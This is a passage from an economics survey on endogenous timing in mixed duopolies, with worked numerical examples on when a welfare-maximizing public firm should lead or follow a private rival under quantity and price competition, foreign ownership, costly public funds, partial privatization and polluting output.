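| Simultaneous play | 8.57 | 2.86 | 61.22 | 8.16 |
| Public leadership | 7.69 | 3.08 | 61.54 | 9.47 |
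| Private leadership | 8.33 | 3.33 | 62.50 | 8.33 |

Both sequential orders are again equilibria, and welfare is higher when the private firm leads. But the private firm gains much less by leading than it does in Pal's model. The public firm cuts only half a unit of output for each unit its rival adds, compared with a whole unit in Pal's model, because the private product is a poor substitute for its own. The private firm can therefore displace little public output by leading. It earns only 0.17 more than in simultaneous play if it leads, and 1.30 more if it follows.

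This makes private leadership the riskier expectation. If the firms expect it, the public firm would lose 1.28 by deviating and the private firm 0.17, a product of 0.22. If they expect public leadership, the public firm would lose 0.31 and the private firm 1.30, a product of 0.41. The private firm would need to be about 88 percent sure that the public firm would wait before it would lead. The public firm should wait if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that its rival will move early, but the private firm's reluctance to lead outweighs the public firm's willingness to wait.

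Matsumura and Ogawa find that welfare is higher under private leadership for every δ between 0 and 1, provided that both firms produce in all three orders. The firms' incentives, however, change with δ:

| Value of δ | Role the private firm prefers | Risk-dominant order |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.655 | Follower | Public leadership |
| About 0.655 to 0.943 | Follower | Private leadership |
| Above about 0.943 | Leader | Private leadership |

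The thresholds do not depend on market size or the firms' costs. In the middle range, the private firm would rather follow, but it has more to gain by leading than it does when the products are less alike. Private leadership is the safer expectation in this range.

When the products are different enough for public leadership to be risk-dominant, Matsumura and Ogawa point out that the public firm can raise welfare by committing not to lead. In the example, if the public firm rules out moving early, the private firm chooses between leading, which earns it 8.33, and simultaneous play, which earns it 8.16. It leads, and welfare is 62.50 instead of 61.54. The private firm would earn more by following, so it would not agree to this order voluntarily. The public firm therefore has to bind itself to waiting before the private firm chooses when to move.

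## Which assumptions the follower result needs

The case for a public firm that waits has so far rested on examples in which demand is linear and the public firm cares only about welfare, which includes all of the rival's profit. In *Endogenous timing in a mixed duopoly*, Amir and De Feo test this case with general demand and cost functions, for two firms that sell the same product and set quantities. They prove that simultaneous play is never an equilibrium of the observable delay game. Which firm leads depends on the shape of demand and on whether the rival is domestic or foreign.

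### Why simultaneous play is never stable

The proof starts from the fact that more public output hurts the private firm, while more private output helps the public firm. Extra private output helps even when it comes from a foreign rival whose profit the public firm does not count, because it lowers the price that buyers pay for everything they import.

Suppose that outputs are strategic substitutes for both firms. The argument then has four steps:

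1. A private leader produces more than in simultaneous play, because it knows that the public firm will make room for it.
2. The public follower could leave its own output unchanged and would still be better off, since private output has risen. Its best response is at least as good as that.
3. A public leader produces less than in simultaneous play, in order to draw out more private output.
4. The private follower could leave its own output unchanged and would earn more, since public output has fallen. Again, its best response is at least as good.

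Each firm therefore prefers either leading or following to moving at the same time as its rival. If both planned to move at the same time, either firm would gain by changing when it moves.

Step 2 needs more care when the rival is domestic, because a private leader might expand until its last unit costs more to make than buyers think it is worth. Amir and De Feo rule out a welfare loss by assuming that the public firm's marginal cost does not fall as its output rises. The public firm then cuts at most one unit for each unit the private firm adds, so the price cannot rise. If the price falls, the private firm loses revenue on the units it already sells, but consumers gain the same amount, so this transfer does not change welfare. Private leadership therefore raises welfare by at least as much as it raises private profit. In the constant-cost example the two gains are equal because the price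 does not change.

The proofs give these conditions for each kind of leadership:

| Rival | Private firm's response to more public output | Public firm's response to more private output | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Produces less | Produces less | Either firm leads |
| Domestic | Produces more | Produces less | Private leadership only |
| Foreign | Produces less | Produces less | Either firm leads |
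| Foreign | Produces more | Produces less | Private leadership only |
| Foreign | Produces less | Produces more | Public leadership only |

A private firm can produce more when the public firm does if the demand curve flattens sharply as output grows. For example, if the price is 1 divided by the square of total output and the private firm has no costs, its most profitable output equals the public firm's. A public leader would then expand to make its rival expand too. The lower price would hurt the private firm, so it would move early rather than follow, and the public firm would accept following.

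The last row of the table shows the opposite case. If the public firm would match a cut in private output, a private leader would cut output to keep the price up. That would lower welfare, so the public firm would refuse to follow.

A public firm facing a domestic rival always produces less when the rival produces more, so public leadership is never the only equilibrium there. When a foreign rival produces more, the public firm produces less if the demand curve flattens as output grows and more if it steepens. The private firm can respond to higher public output by producing more only where demand flattens. The two firms therefore cannot both respond to higher rival output by producing more, which is the only combination that would return a mixed duopoly to simultaneous play under Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi's classification.

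### Costs that rise with output

With constant costs and a large enough market, the private firm wants to lead and the public firm wants to follow. Kiyono and Tomaru (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in Mixed Duopoly with Increasing Marginal Costs*, show that this agreement depends on constant costs. If marginal costs rise with output, either firm may prefer either role, though both sequential orders remain equilibria, as in Pal's model.

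In the quadratic-cost example, where both firms' marginal costs rise at rate 1, each firm prefers to follow. But if the rate is below about 0.09, the private firm prefers to lead. At a rate of 0.05, for example, it earns 0.0078 as leader and 0.0058 as follower. Its gain from leading depends on how much the public firm cuts its output in response. For each unit the private leader adds, the public follower cuts almost a whole unit when its marginal costs rise slowly, but only half a unit when the rate is 1.

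The public firm's costs may also rise faster than its rival's. Kawasaki, Ohkawa and Okamura, in *Endogenous timing game of mixed duopoly with partial foreign ownership*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2020, keep the private firm's rate at 1 and let the public firm's be higher. If the public firm's rate is 3 and the rival is domestic, their model gives these outcomes:

| Order | Welfare | Private profit |
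|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0.2645 | 0.1116 |
| Public leadership | 0.2656 | 0.1187 |
| Private leadership | 0.2713 | 0.1125 |

Welfare is still highest when the private firm leads. But the public follower now cuts its output by only a quarter of a unit for each unit the private firm adds, so the private firm gains very little by leading (0.0009) and much more by following (0.0071). The product of the two firms' losses from deviating is about 6 millionths under private leadership and 8 millionths under public leadership, which makes public leadership the safer expectation. In the formulas, the switch to public leadership comes when the public firm's cost rate is about 2.1. So Matsumura and Ogawa's finding that private leadership is always risk-dominant does not extend to a public firm whose costs rise much faster than its rival's.

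### A rival whose profit goes abroad

A government may leave the rival's profit out of welfare because it goes to foreign shareholders. In the earlier quadratic-cost example, with both rates at 1, the public firm's best output is then 1/2, whatever the foreign firm produces. Its last unit costs 0.50 to make and sells for 0.33. The public firm accepts this loss because the unit also lowers the price of imports, which saves buyers another 0.17. If the foreign firm produces slightly more, the price falls, but the saving grows because there are more imports. When demand is a straight line, these two effects cancel exactly.

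A foreign leader therefore cannot induce the public firm to make room, and it chooses the same output as in simultaneous play. The firms face this choice of timing, with welfare first and foreign profit second:

| | Foreign firm early | Foreign firm late |
|---|---|---|
| **Public firm early** | 0.2639, 0.0417 | 0.2647, 0.0467 |
| **Public firm late** | 0.2639, 0.0417 | 0.2639, 0.0417 |

These are Cornes and Sepahvand's figures from the opening section, divided by 100. The public firm never loses by moving early and gains if its rival waits. The foreign firm never loses by waiting and gains if the public firm moves early. Public leadership is therefore the natural outcome, and Matsumura found the same for a foreign rival in 2003, as Ohnishi (2025) recounts in *Stackelberg mixed duopoly with a partially foreign-owned competitor*. Lu points out that Matsumura's result missed a second equilibrium,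 in which the foreign firm leads. This is the bottom-left cell of the table, where neither firm would gain by changing its timing alone, but both are better off under public leadership.

Amir and De Feo also consider it most plausible that the public firm leads when the rival is foreign. In the example, leading raises welfare by only 0.0008, about a third of one percent.

#### Partial foreign ownership

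Many firms have both domestic and foreign shareholders. Kawasaki and colleagues count only the domestic share of the private firm's profit in welfare. With equal costs, the formulas in their draft imply three ranges:

| Foreign share of the private firm | Order with higher welfare | Risk-dominant order |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 15% | Private leadership | Private leadership |
| About 15% to 83% | Private leadership | Public leadership |
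| Above about 83% | Public leadership | Public leadership |

Private leadership is thus better for welfare until foreigners own most of the private firm, but it stops being the safer outcome to expect at a much lower foreign share. As that share grows, a public follower cuts its output less in response to a private leader's. When foreigners own half the private firm, the public firm cuts only a quarter of a unit for each unit the private firm produces. The private firm would then earn 0.0500 by leading, 0.0496 in simultaneous play and 0.0562 by following. It would have to be about 94 percent sure that the public firm would wait before moving early was worthwhile.

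Both sequential orders remain equilibria in this model whatever the foreign share, although with an entirely foreign rival neither firm would lose anything by abandoning private leadership. Ohnishi allows curved demand and finds that a high foreign share can eliminate private leadership, but only if the demand curve steepens as output grows. Suppose the price is 1 minus the square of total output. The public firm then cuts its output when the private firm expands only if the ratio of domestic to foreign ownership is larger than the private firm's share of total output. If the private firm sells half of the total, domestic shareholders must own more than a third of it. Below that, the public firm would respond to a cut in private output by cutting its own, so it chooses to lead.

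#### Domestic and foreign rivals together

The public firm's role changes again when it faces both domestic and foreign private firms. Lu studies this case with constant costs and at least three dates, and finds that the public firm follows all the domestic firms in every equilibrium. It moves after the foreign firms or at the same time as them, but never leads all of them.

The constant-cost example from the previous section shows why. The price is 10 minus total output, and a unit costs the public firm 1 and private firms nothing. If the only rival is foreign, welfare is 40.63 when the firms move simultaneously and 40.67 when the public firm leads. If there is also one domestic private firm and the public firm follows, the domestic firm makes 9 units, the foreign firm makes half a unit and the public firm makes none. The price is then 0.50 and welfare is 49.63. If the public firm led both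 rivals, welfare would be 41.50.

Leading would gain little at the foreign firm's expense, while waiting lets an efficient domestic firm replace almost all the output the public firm would otherwise produce. The price in this example is below the public firm's unit cost. The idle public firm still keeps the price down because it would be willing to sell at a loss to make imports cheaper.

### When public money is costly

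A public firm that loses money needs tax funding, and taxes discourage work or trade. Capuano and De Feo (2009), in *On Public Inefficiencies in a Mixed Duopoly*, include this harm in the public firm's objective. Raising one euro in taxes costs society 1 + λ euros, where λ is the shadow cost of public funds. A euro of public profit replaces a euro of taxes, so it is also worth 1 + λ euros. The public firm therefore maximizes ordinary welfare plus λ times its own profit, and it behaves more like a private firm as λ grows.

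Their model has constant costs and a price equal to 1 minus total output. A unit costs the private firm nothing and the public firm c. When c is 0.1, their conditions give these outcomes:

| Shadow cost λ | Equilibrium of the timing game |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.59 | Either firm leads |
| About 0.59 to 0.74 | Private leadership only |
| Above about 0.74 | Simultaneous play |

An extra private unit helps the public firm's objective by adding to the supply of cheap goods, but hurts it by lowering the price at which the public firm sells. The harm is greater when λ is high, and near the simultaneous outcome it outweighs the benefit once λ passes 0.59. A public leader would then produce more to reduce its rival's output, and the private firm would no longer agree to follow.

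The public firm is still willing to follow somewhat beyond that point. When the private firm leads, it expands a great deal and the public firm's output shrinks. The fewer units the public firm sells, the less it loses from a lower price, so a large expansion by its rival can help it even where a small one would hurt. Capuano and De Feo also note that total output rises under private leadership and falls under public leadership. Above 0.74, even a large expansion is not enough to make the public firm willing to follow, and the firms move simultaneously, as two private firms would.

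Capuano and De Feo prove that private leadership is risk-dominant wherever both sequential orders are equilibria. Some concern for money can also lead the public follower to produce. With c at 0.1, the follower produces nothing while λ is below 1/7, as in Pal's model, but produces a positive amount once λ is higher.

However, sequential play requires the public firm to have a large enough cost disadvantage. If it were as efficient as its rival, any positive λ would lead to simultaneous play. The threshold rises with λ, so a cost disadvantage that supports sequential play when public money is cheap may be too small when it is expensive.

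This analysis also changes the advice on whether a public firm should pursue profit. Suppose λ is zero and c is 0.15. If the firms move simultaneously, welfare is higher when the public firm maximizes profit (0.392) than when it maximizes welfare (0.384). But if the firms choose their timing, a welfare-maximizing public firm can follow, which gives welfare of 0.489, or lead, which gives 0.395. Two profit-maximizing firms always move simultaneously, so welfare stays at 0.392. Capuano and De Feo prove that when firms choose their timing in their model, switching the public firm's goal to profit always lowers welfare unless the switch makes that firm more efficient.

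### A firm that gives welfare only part of the weight

A welfare-oriented firm may have private shareholders, or may need profit to survive, as a safety-motivated lab does. Economists model this by having the firm maximize w times welfare plus (1 − w) times its own profit. The firm is the public firm of the earlier models when w = 1 and an ordinary private firm when w = 0. As w falls from 1 to 0, the firm at some point stops gaining from its rival's output.

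#### Where the benefit disappears

The quadratic-cost example with a domestic rival shows where this happens. Write q₀ for the partly welfare-oriented firm's output and q₁ for the private firm's. The first firm's best output is (1 − q₁)/(3 − w), and the private firm's is (1 − q₀)/3. In simultaneous play, this gives:

- q₀ = 2/(8 − 3w)
- q₁ = (2 − w)/(8 − 3w)

If the private firm produces slightly more, welfare rises per extra unit by the price minus that firm's marginal cost. In simultaneous play this gap equals q₁, because the private firm stops expanding when the profit on one more unit just offsets the lower price on the q₁ units it already sells. The first firm's profit falls by q₀ because the price drops on all q₀ units it sells. Its objective therefore changes by wq₁ − (1 − w)q₀.

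Substituting the two outputs shows that the change is positive if w(2 − w) > 2(1 − w), or equivalently w² − 4w + 2 < 0, which holds for weights between 2 − √2 and 1. The welfare-oriented firm therefore gains from a small rise in its rival's output only if its weight on welfare exceeds about 0.59. Below that, it would lead as a private firm does, expanding to make its rival produce less, and the rival would refuse to follow.

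The welfare-oriented firm needs a slightly higher weight, about 0.63, to be willing to follow. At w = 0.6, it would benefit if the private firm's output rose a little above its simultaneous level of 0.226. But the private firm's costs rise as it expands, so each further unit is worth less to the welfare-oriented firm. A private leader would produce 0.269, which would reduce the welfare-oriented firm's objective from 0.2298 to 0.2293.

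#### The middle range

Capuano and De Feo's objective has the same form, with w equal to 1/(1 + λ), so their results can stand beside these:

| Equilibrium | Constant costs, c = 0.1 | Rising costs, both rates 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Either firm leads | w above 0.63 | w above 0.63 |
| One order only | 0.57 to 0.63: private leadership | 0.59 to 0.63: public leadership |
| Simultaneous play | w below 0.57 | w below 0.59 |

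The thresholds are similar partly by coincidence, because those in the constant-cost column depend on c. The firm's role in the middle range differs between the two columns. With constant costs, a large private expansion helps the firm more than a small one, so it accepts the follower's role before its rival would. With rising costs the reverse is true, and the firm can lead before it is willing to follow.

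Matsumura and Ogawa also studied partial welfare weights in 2010, by letting the state sell part of the public firm. Depending on how much is sold, they report simultaneous play, private leadership alone, or both sequential orders. In their abstract, they associate simultaneous play with a low degree of privatization and both orders with a high one. This must be the wrong way round if the degree of privatization means the share sold. If the state has sold nothing, the firm is Pal's public firm, for which both orders are equilibria, and if it has sold everything, the firm is a private quantity-setter, which moves simultaneously with its rival. The correct sequence, as the state sells more, is therefore both orders, then private leadership alone, then simultaneous play. Capuano and De Feo's results for the same kind of objective and constant costs run in the same direction.

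Naya (2015), in *Endogenous timing in a mixed duopoly model*, lets the products differ and finds that the timing depends on how different they are and on the degree of privatization. For a medium degree of privatization, Naya obtains public leadership where Matsumura and Ogawa obtain private leadership. The table shows that a change in costs is enough to produce such a reversal, even without differentiated products.

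#### Choosing the weight

A government that can choose the weight has to consider how its choice affects the timing. Kawasaki, Ohkawa and Okamura (2022), in *Optimal partial privatization in an endogenous timing game*, let the government choose the weight before the firms choose when to move, and use risk dominance to select among equilibria. Costs rise with output, as in the quadratic example. The government sells part of the public firm when the rival is domestic, and the private firm leads, but it keeps the whole firm when the rival is foreign, and the public firm leads.

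The difference comes from what the firm can commit to in each role. A leader fixes its output directly, so a government that wants the highest welfare can do no better than have the leader maximize welfare. A follower's output depends on its goal. Giving it some interest in profit makes it produce less, which leaves more of the market to its rival. In the quadratic example with private leadership, welfare is highest when w is about 0.9, but it is only about 0.0004 higher than when w is 1.

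Hamada studied the same choice for a domestic rival but did not select between the two sequential equilibria. Kawasaki and colleagues report that his model allows either partial privatization or full state ownership, depending on which firm leads. How much weight a welfare-oriented firm should put on welfare therefore depends on whether it expects to lead or follow, but that weight also affects which role it can play.

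#### Concern for consumers instead of total welfare

A private company with social aims may give no weight to its rival's profit. In one common model, such a firm maximizes its own profit plus a fraction of consumer surplus. When the rival produces more and the price falls, consumers gain on every unit sold in the market, and the firm loses on the units it sells itself. For any downward-sloping demand curve, the firm therefore benefits from its rival's expansion if the fraction is larger than its own share of total output. The larger the firm's market share, the more weight it must give to consumers to benefit.

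With the quadratic costs used above, the fraction has to exceed 2/3. In a working paper on trade policy, Cho, Lee and Hoang similarly find that the outcome depends on the strength of the social aim. In their model, a socially responsible domestic firm competes with a foreign one, and the government sets a tariff. If the domestic firm's social concern is small, the only equilibrium of the timing game is simultaneous play, which never gives the highest welfare. Foreign leadership gives the highest welfare when the concern is intermediate, and domestic leadership does when the concern is smaller or larger.

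The firm's social aims may also conflict with one another. Garcia, Leal and Lee (2019), in *Endogenous Timing with a Socially Responsible Firm*, model a firm that cares about the environment as well as consumers, in a market where production pollutes and firms can pay to clean up. Consumers benefit from more output, but the environment benefits from less output or more cleanup. The responsible firm may produce and clean up more or less aggressively, depending on the relative strength of the two concerns. A firm's broad aims are therefore not enough to predict whether it wants its rival to expand, or whether it would use leadership to let the rival grow or to hold it back.

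## Theory with price competition: why the public firm would rather lead

The public firms described so far choose how much to produce. Many firms instead set a price and serve whoever wants to buy, and in that case the public firm would rather lead than wait. *Endogenous Timing in a Mixed Duopoly: Price Competition* (Bárcena-Ruiz, 2007) models a public firm and a domestic private rival playing the observable delay game in prices. Each firm wants to lead and neither will follow, so both set their prices early, at the same time.

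### Why the two prices move together

The order of moves matters here only if the products differ. Bárcena-Ruiz notes that if two firms with the same constant unit cost sold identical products, the price would equal that cost whichever firm moved first. When products differ, a firm that charges more than its rival still keeps some customers.

*Endogenous Public and Private Leadership with Diverging Social and Private Marginal Costs* (Haraguchi and Matsumura, 2020) uses the same demand as Bárcena-Ruiz. If the demand intercept is 1, the differentiation parameter is 0.5 and production costs nothing, each firm sells (0.5 − its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price)/0.75. This is the earlier market with differentiated products, with an intercept of 1 instead of 10.

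The private firm's best price is 0.25 plus a quarter of the public firm's price. When the public firm charges more, some of its customers switch to the private firm, which then gains more from raising its own price because it sells more units.

The public firm's best price is half the private firm's. The private firm charges more than its cost, so buyers buy too few of its units. If the public firm raises its price slightly, they buy half a private unit more for every public unit they give up. With no production costs, each unit is worth its price to society, so the gain and loss balance when the public price is half the private one. Lee and colleagues point out that a public firm that sets quantities prices at marginal cost instead, because it cannot redirect buyers in this way.

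Prices are thus strategic complements for both firms, but the firms want to move prices in opposite directions. The private firm gains customers when the public firm's price is high, so as leader it raises its own price to pull the public price up. The public firm wants the private price to fall towards cost, so as leader it cuts its own price.

### Why neither firm will wait

The formulas give these outcomes:

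| Order | Public price | Private price | Consumer surplus | Private profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.4218 | 0.1088 | 0.6259 |
| Public leadership | 0.077 | 0.269 | 0.4744 | 0.0966 | 0.6282 |
| Private leadership | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.3889 | 0.1111 | 0.6111 |

A public leader cuts its price from 0.143 to 0.077. By itself, the first part of the cut barely reduces welfare, because 0.143 was the best response to the private firm's price. The private firm then lowers its price too. Under private leadership both prices rise, which benefits the private firm at the expense of consumers.

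The firms therefore face this choice of timing, with welfare first and private profit second:

| | Private firm early | Private firm late |
|---|---|---|
| **Public firm early** | 0.6259, 0.1088 | 0.6282, 0.0966 |
| **Public firm late** | 0.6111, 0.1111 | 0.6259, 0.1088 |

Each firm does better by moving early, whatever the other does. If the private firm moves early, the public firm would reduce welfare from 0.6259 to 0.6111 by waiting. If the private firm waits, the public firm can raise welfare to 0.6282 by moving early. By moving early, the private firm earns 0.1088 instead of 0.0966 when the public firm also moves early, and 0.1111 instead of 0.1088 when the public firm waits.

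If both firms in this market maximized profit, they would move sequentially, like the price-setters in the opening section, because the leader would raise its price and the follower would benefit. In a mixed duopoly, the private firm refuses to follow because a public leader lowers its price.

The public firm would gain only 0.0024 by leading but would lose 0.0147 by following, so when firms set prices, it has more reason to avoid following than to secure the lead.

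Bárcena-Ruiz assumes equal costs but reports that the result also holds if the private firm is more efficient. The result does depend on who sets the prices. In *Endogenous timing in a mixed duopoly: price competition with managerial delegation*, Nakamura and Inoue (2009) let the owners of both firms delegate to managers under incentive contracts and find that both owners then prefer to set prices as late as possible.

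### When private units cost society more than the firm pays

Haraguchi and Matsumura extend the model by letting foreigners own part of the private firm and by letting the social cost of each unit that firm produces differ from the firm's own cost. Pollution or a production subsidy makes the social cost higher than the firm's, while a production tax or a royalty paid to a domestic licensor makes it lower. Every timing pattern can then occur: simultaneous play, public leadership alone, private leadership alone, or either firm leading.

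In the example, the private firm pays nothing to produce, so the gap between social and private cost is simply the social cost of a private unit. With a domestic rival, their formulas give these results:

| Gap | Equilibrium | Leadership with higher welfare | Role the private firm prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Simultaneous play | Public | Leader |
| 0.25 to 0.268 | Public leadership only | Public | Leader |
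| 0.268 to 0.288 | Either firm leads | Private | Leader |
| 0.288 to 0.978 | Either firm leads | Private | Follower |
| Above 0.978 | Either firm leads | Public | Follower |

Welfare is highest when the private price equals the full social cost of a private unit and the public price equals the public firm's cost. The size of the gap therefore determines whether the public firm wants the private price to rise or fall.

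At a gap of 0.25, the private firm's price in simultaneous play is also 0.25, which equals the social cost. If the gap is smaller, the private price is too high, and a public leader would cut its own price to bring it down. If the gap is larger, the private price is too low, so a public leader charges more than it would in simultaneous play, which makes the private firm willing to follow.

But the public firm is not yet willing to follow, because a private leader would raise its price too far. At a gap of 0.26, the private price is 0.249 in simultaneous play and 0.290 when the private firm leads, so simultaneous play comes closer to the right price. At a gap of about 0.268, the two prices are equally far from the right one, and beyond that the public firm prefers following to simultaneous play. Private leadership also begins to yield more welfare than public leadership at almost the same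 gap, because a public leader changes its price very little here and gains almost nothing over simultaneous play.

Private leadership gives the best attainable welfare at a gap of about 0.286, where the private leader charges exactly the social cost. Above 0.288, the private firm earns more by following than by leading, because as the gap grows, a public leader sets its price further above the level it would choose if both firms moved at once.

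As the gap grows further, the private price falls too far below social cost whichever firm leads. The public firm responds to the larger gap by cutting its price to draw buyers away from the private firm, which then cuts its price too. A public leader cuts less than a public follower because it wants to keep the private price up. Once the gap passes 0.714, the private price is higher under public leadership. The welfare ranking does not change until the gap reaches 0.978, because a public leader has to give up its best response to the private price in order to influence that price.

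As the gap grows, the welfare ranking thus changes from public leadership to private leadership and back again. Haraguchi and Matsumura prove that this happens whenever the private firm has at least some domestic owners. In the example, no private unit is worth making once the gap exceeds 0.5, because even the first would be worth less to buyers than it costs society. With a domestic rival, their formulas always put the return to public leadership beyond the point where private production stops being worthwhile. That return therefore matters less than it may seem, since a government that could restrict or close the private firm would do so before the gap grew that large.

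#### Foreign owners

When only one order of moves is stable, the foreign-owned share of the private firm determines which firm leads. In the example, the public firm leads if foreigners own less than about 46 percent of the private firm, and the private firm leads if they own more. The dividing line is close to 50 percent when the products have little in common and falls as they become more alike.

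This happens because a foreign share changes how a large price increase affects welfare. When a domestic firm raises its price, the payments from its remaining customers stay within the economy. The harm comes from lost sales, and each lost sale reduces welfare more when the price is already high. A large increase can therefore be worse than a small one, and the public firm may refuse to follow a private leader. When a foreign firm raises its price, the higher payments are also a loss to the economy, but fewer customers make them as the price rises. This can make a large increase better than a small one, so the public firm accepts following at a gap where it would not yet want a small increase.

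In this example, a single firm can lead only when the gap falls within a narrow range. With a domestic rival, public leadership is the only equilibrium for gaps between 0.25 and 0.268. If foreigners own 80 percent of the rival, private leadership is the only equilibrium for gaps between about 0.277 and 0.279. These ranges are not much wider when the products are closer substitutes. With a differentiation parameter of 0.9 and a domestic rival, the range for public leadership is 0.05 to 0.072.

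If the private firm is wholly foreign-owned, all its profit goes abroad, so the public firm no longer gains by steering buyers towards the private product. The public firm's best price then does not depend on the private price. A private leader cannot influence it, and public leadership never gives lower welfare than private leadership. Haraguchi and Matsumura warn against relying on models with a wholly foreign rival, because this welfare result fails if domestic investors own any of the private firm.

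#### A supplier that charges the firms different prices

Lee and colleagues find another way that public leadership can arise. In their model, both firms buy an essential input from a foreign monopolist, who can charge them different prices. The monopolist charges the private firm more because a higher price reduces that firm's purchases less than it would reduce the public firm's. This disadvantage is largest when the private firm leads and smallest when it follows, so the private firm chooses to follow. If the government bans price discrimination, the firms move simultaneously again, and both welfare and the firms' profits are higher than under public leadership with discrimination.

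### The same market with prices and with quantities

The choice between prices and quantities is enough to reverse the advice to the public firm, even when demand and costs are the same. With no gap and a domestic rival, the example gives:

| Order | Welfare, prices | Welfare, quantities | Private profit, prices | Private profit, quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0.6259 | 0.6122 | 0.1088 | 0.0816 |
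| Public leadership | 0.6282 | 0.6154 | 0.0966 | 0.0947 |
| Private leadership | 0.6111 | 0.6250 | 0.1111 | 0.0833 |

When the firms set quantities, a private leader produces more and a public leader produces less, and the rival welcomes either change. This is why Pal found that the firms move in sequence. When they set prices instead, each leader does something its rival dislikes.

A large enough gap between social and private cost changes simultaneous play to sequential play when the firms compete on price, and sequential play to simultaneous play when they compete on quantity. In the quantity example, the change happens at a gap of about 0.286. Beyond that point, an extra unit from the private firm costs society more than buyers pay for it, so the public firm no longer wants its rival to expand.

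### Prices or quantities: what firms commit to

One way to decide between the models is to let the firms choose whether to compete on price or quantity. Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, let two private firms offer customers either a price contract, which fixes the price, or a quantity contract, which fixes the amount. If the products are substitutes, each firm does better with a quantity contract whatever its rival does. Matsumura and Ogawa (2012), in *Price versus quantity in a mixed duopoly*, find that when one of the firms is public, both choose price contracts instead.

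The example shows why. These are the outcomes when the firms move simultaneously, with welfare first and private profit second:

| | Private firm fixes price | Private firm fixes quantity |
|---|---|---|
| **Public firm fixes price** | 0.6259, 0.1088 | 0.6250, 0.0833 |
| **Public firm fixes quantity** | 0.6111, 0.1111 | 0.6122, 0.0816 |

If the private firm fixes its quantity, the public firm cannot send it more buyers and has no reason to charge more than cost. The private firm avoids this by fixing its price. The public firm also prefers to fix its price, because it can then serve customers who leave the private firm when that firm charges more. If it fixed its quantity, it could not serve them, and the private firm would face less pressure to keep its price down.

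Haraguchi and Matsumura report that Din and Sun extended this in 2016 and still found simultaneous price-setting. But *Price versus quantity in a mixed duopoly with foreign penetration* (Haraguchi and Matsumura, 2014) finds that quantity competition can emerge if few enough of the customers are domestic.

These models assume that a firm can choose either kind of contract and keep to it. In many industries the binding commitment is capacity, which takes longer to change than a price. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that if two private firms first build capacity and then set prices, the outcome is the same as in quantity competition. A firm already selling all it can produce gains nothing by cutting its price. In *The Kreps-Scheinkman game in mixed duopolies*, Bakó and Tasnádi (2015) prove the same result for a public and a private firm when each additional unit of capacity costs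 more than the last. Their proof covers identical products, so it supports quantity models like De Fraja and Delbono's more directly than models with differentiated products.

Capacity decisions also restore sequential play. *Endogenous Timing in a Mixed Duopoly and Private Duopoly* (2009) examines firms that choose capacity and then quantity, and can choose when to make each decision. A public and a private firm never move simultaneously at either stage, whereas two private firms do so at both.

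Lee and colleagues list petroleum, natural gas, chemicals and aircraft as industries where firms compete in quantities, and airlines, tobacco, mobile phone services and pharmaceuticals as ones where they compete in prices. An industry can also switch from one kind of competition to the other. Haraguchi and Matsumura suggest that quantity models suited Japanese lending while funds were hard to raise, and that price models became more appropriate after monetary easing began in 2001. If so, waiting for rivals to move first could have stopped being the right choice for a public lender once funds were plentiful.

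## Theory with harmful output: when the rival's activity does damage

In most of the quantity models so far, the public firm benefits when its rival produces more. Amir and De Feo's *Endogenous timing in a mixed duopoly* relies on this to prove that the firms never move simultaneously. If private production does enough damage to outsiders, for example through pollution, the public firm prefers its rival to produce less. It then has a reason to lead and a stronger reason not to follow.

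### A rival whose output does damage

Take the quadratic-cost example again, with one domestic private firm and both cost rates at 1. Suppose that each private unit also does 0.5 of damage, while public production is clean. Neither reaction function changes. The private firm ignores the damage, and the public firm takes private output as given when it chooses its best response, so it takes the damage as given too. The outcomes are:

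| Order | Public output | Private output | Damage | Welfare | Private profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.2200 | 0.0600 |
| Public leadership | 0.464 | 0.179 | 0.089 | 0.2232 | 0.0478 |
| Private leadership | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.2031 | 0.0625 |

When the public firm leads, it now produces more than in simultaneous play instead of less. In simultaneous play the price is 0.40, and the private firm's last unit costs 0.20 to make and does 0.50 of damage, so society loses 0.30 on it. The public firm's last unit costs 0.40 to make, the same as the price. If the public firm makes slightly more, society loses almost nothing on the extra output, and the private firm cuts its output by a third of a unit for each unit the public firm adds. The public firm raises its output to 0.464, where society loses 0.107 on the last unit and gains the same amount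 from the private output it displaces.

A public follower does badly because it still cuts its own output when its rival produces more. The private leader knows this and expands its output to 0.25, as it does when that output is harmless. The extra output that made following better for welfare in the harmless case now causes the welfare loss.

The firms face this choice of timing, with welfare first and private profit second:

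| | Private firm early | Private firm late |
|---|---|---|
| **Public firm early** | 0.2200, 0.0600 | 0.2232, 0.0478 |
| **Public firm late** | 0.2031, 0.0625 | 0.2200, 0.0600 |

Each firm does better by moving early whatever the other does, so both move early and neither leads. As in price competition, the public firm would lose more by following (0.0169) than it would gain by leading (0.0032).

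Leadership is also a weak remedy for damage this large. The highest attainable welfare is 0.25, reached when the public firm produces half a unit and the private firm produces nothing. Even if the private firm agreed to follow, public leadership would close only about a tenth of the gap between welfare under simultaneous play and that maximum. A government that could shut down or tax the private firm would do much better.

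#### How much damage it takes

The public leader still holds back output when damage is below 0.2 per unit, but expands it when damage is above 0.2. The threshold is 0.2 because, in simultaneous play, the private firm's last unit sells for 0.2 more than it costs to make, so damage of 0.2 cancels that unit's value to society. The private firm welcomes the leader's restraint but refuses to follow when the leader expands.

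The public firm stops being willing to follow a little earlier, at 0.1625. A private leader makes a quarter of a unit, compared with a fifth in simultaneous play. Its costs rise as it expands, so the extra units are worth less than the last unit it makes in simultaneous play. The public firm already prefers leading to following from about 0.161. Between 0.1625 and 0.2, public leadership is the only equilibrium.

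### When both firms do damage

Now let every unit do 0.5 of damage, whichever firm makes it. The public firm counts the damage from its own production, so it makes much less:

| Order | Public output | Private output | Damage | Welfare | Private profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.2000 | 0.0700 | 0.1350 |
| Public leadership | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.2143 | 0.0714 | 0.1224 |
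| Private leadership | 0.063 | 0.375 | 0.2188 | 0.0508 | 0.1406 |

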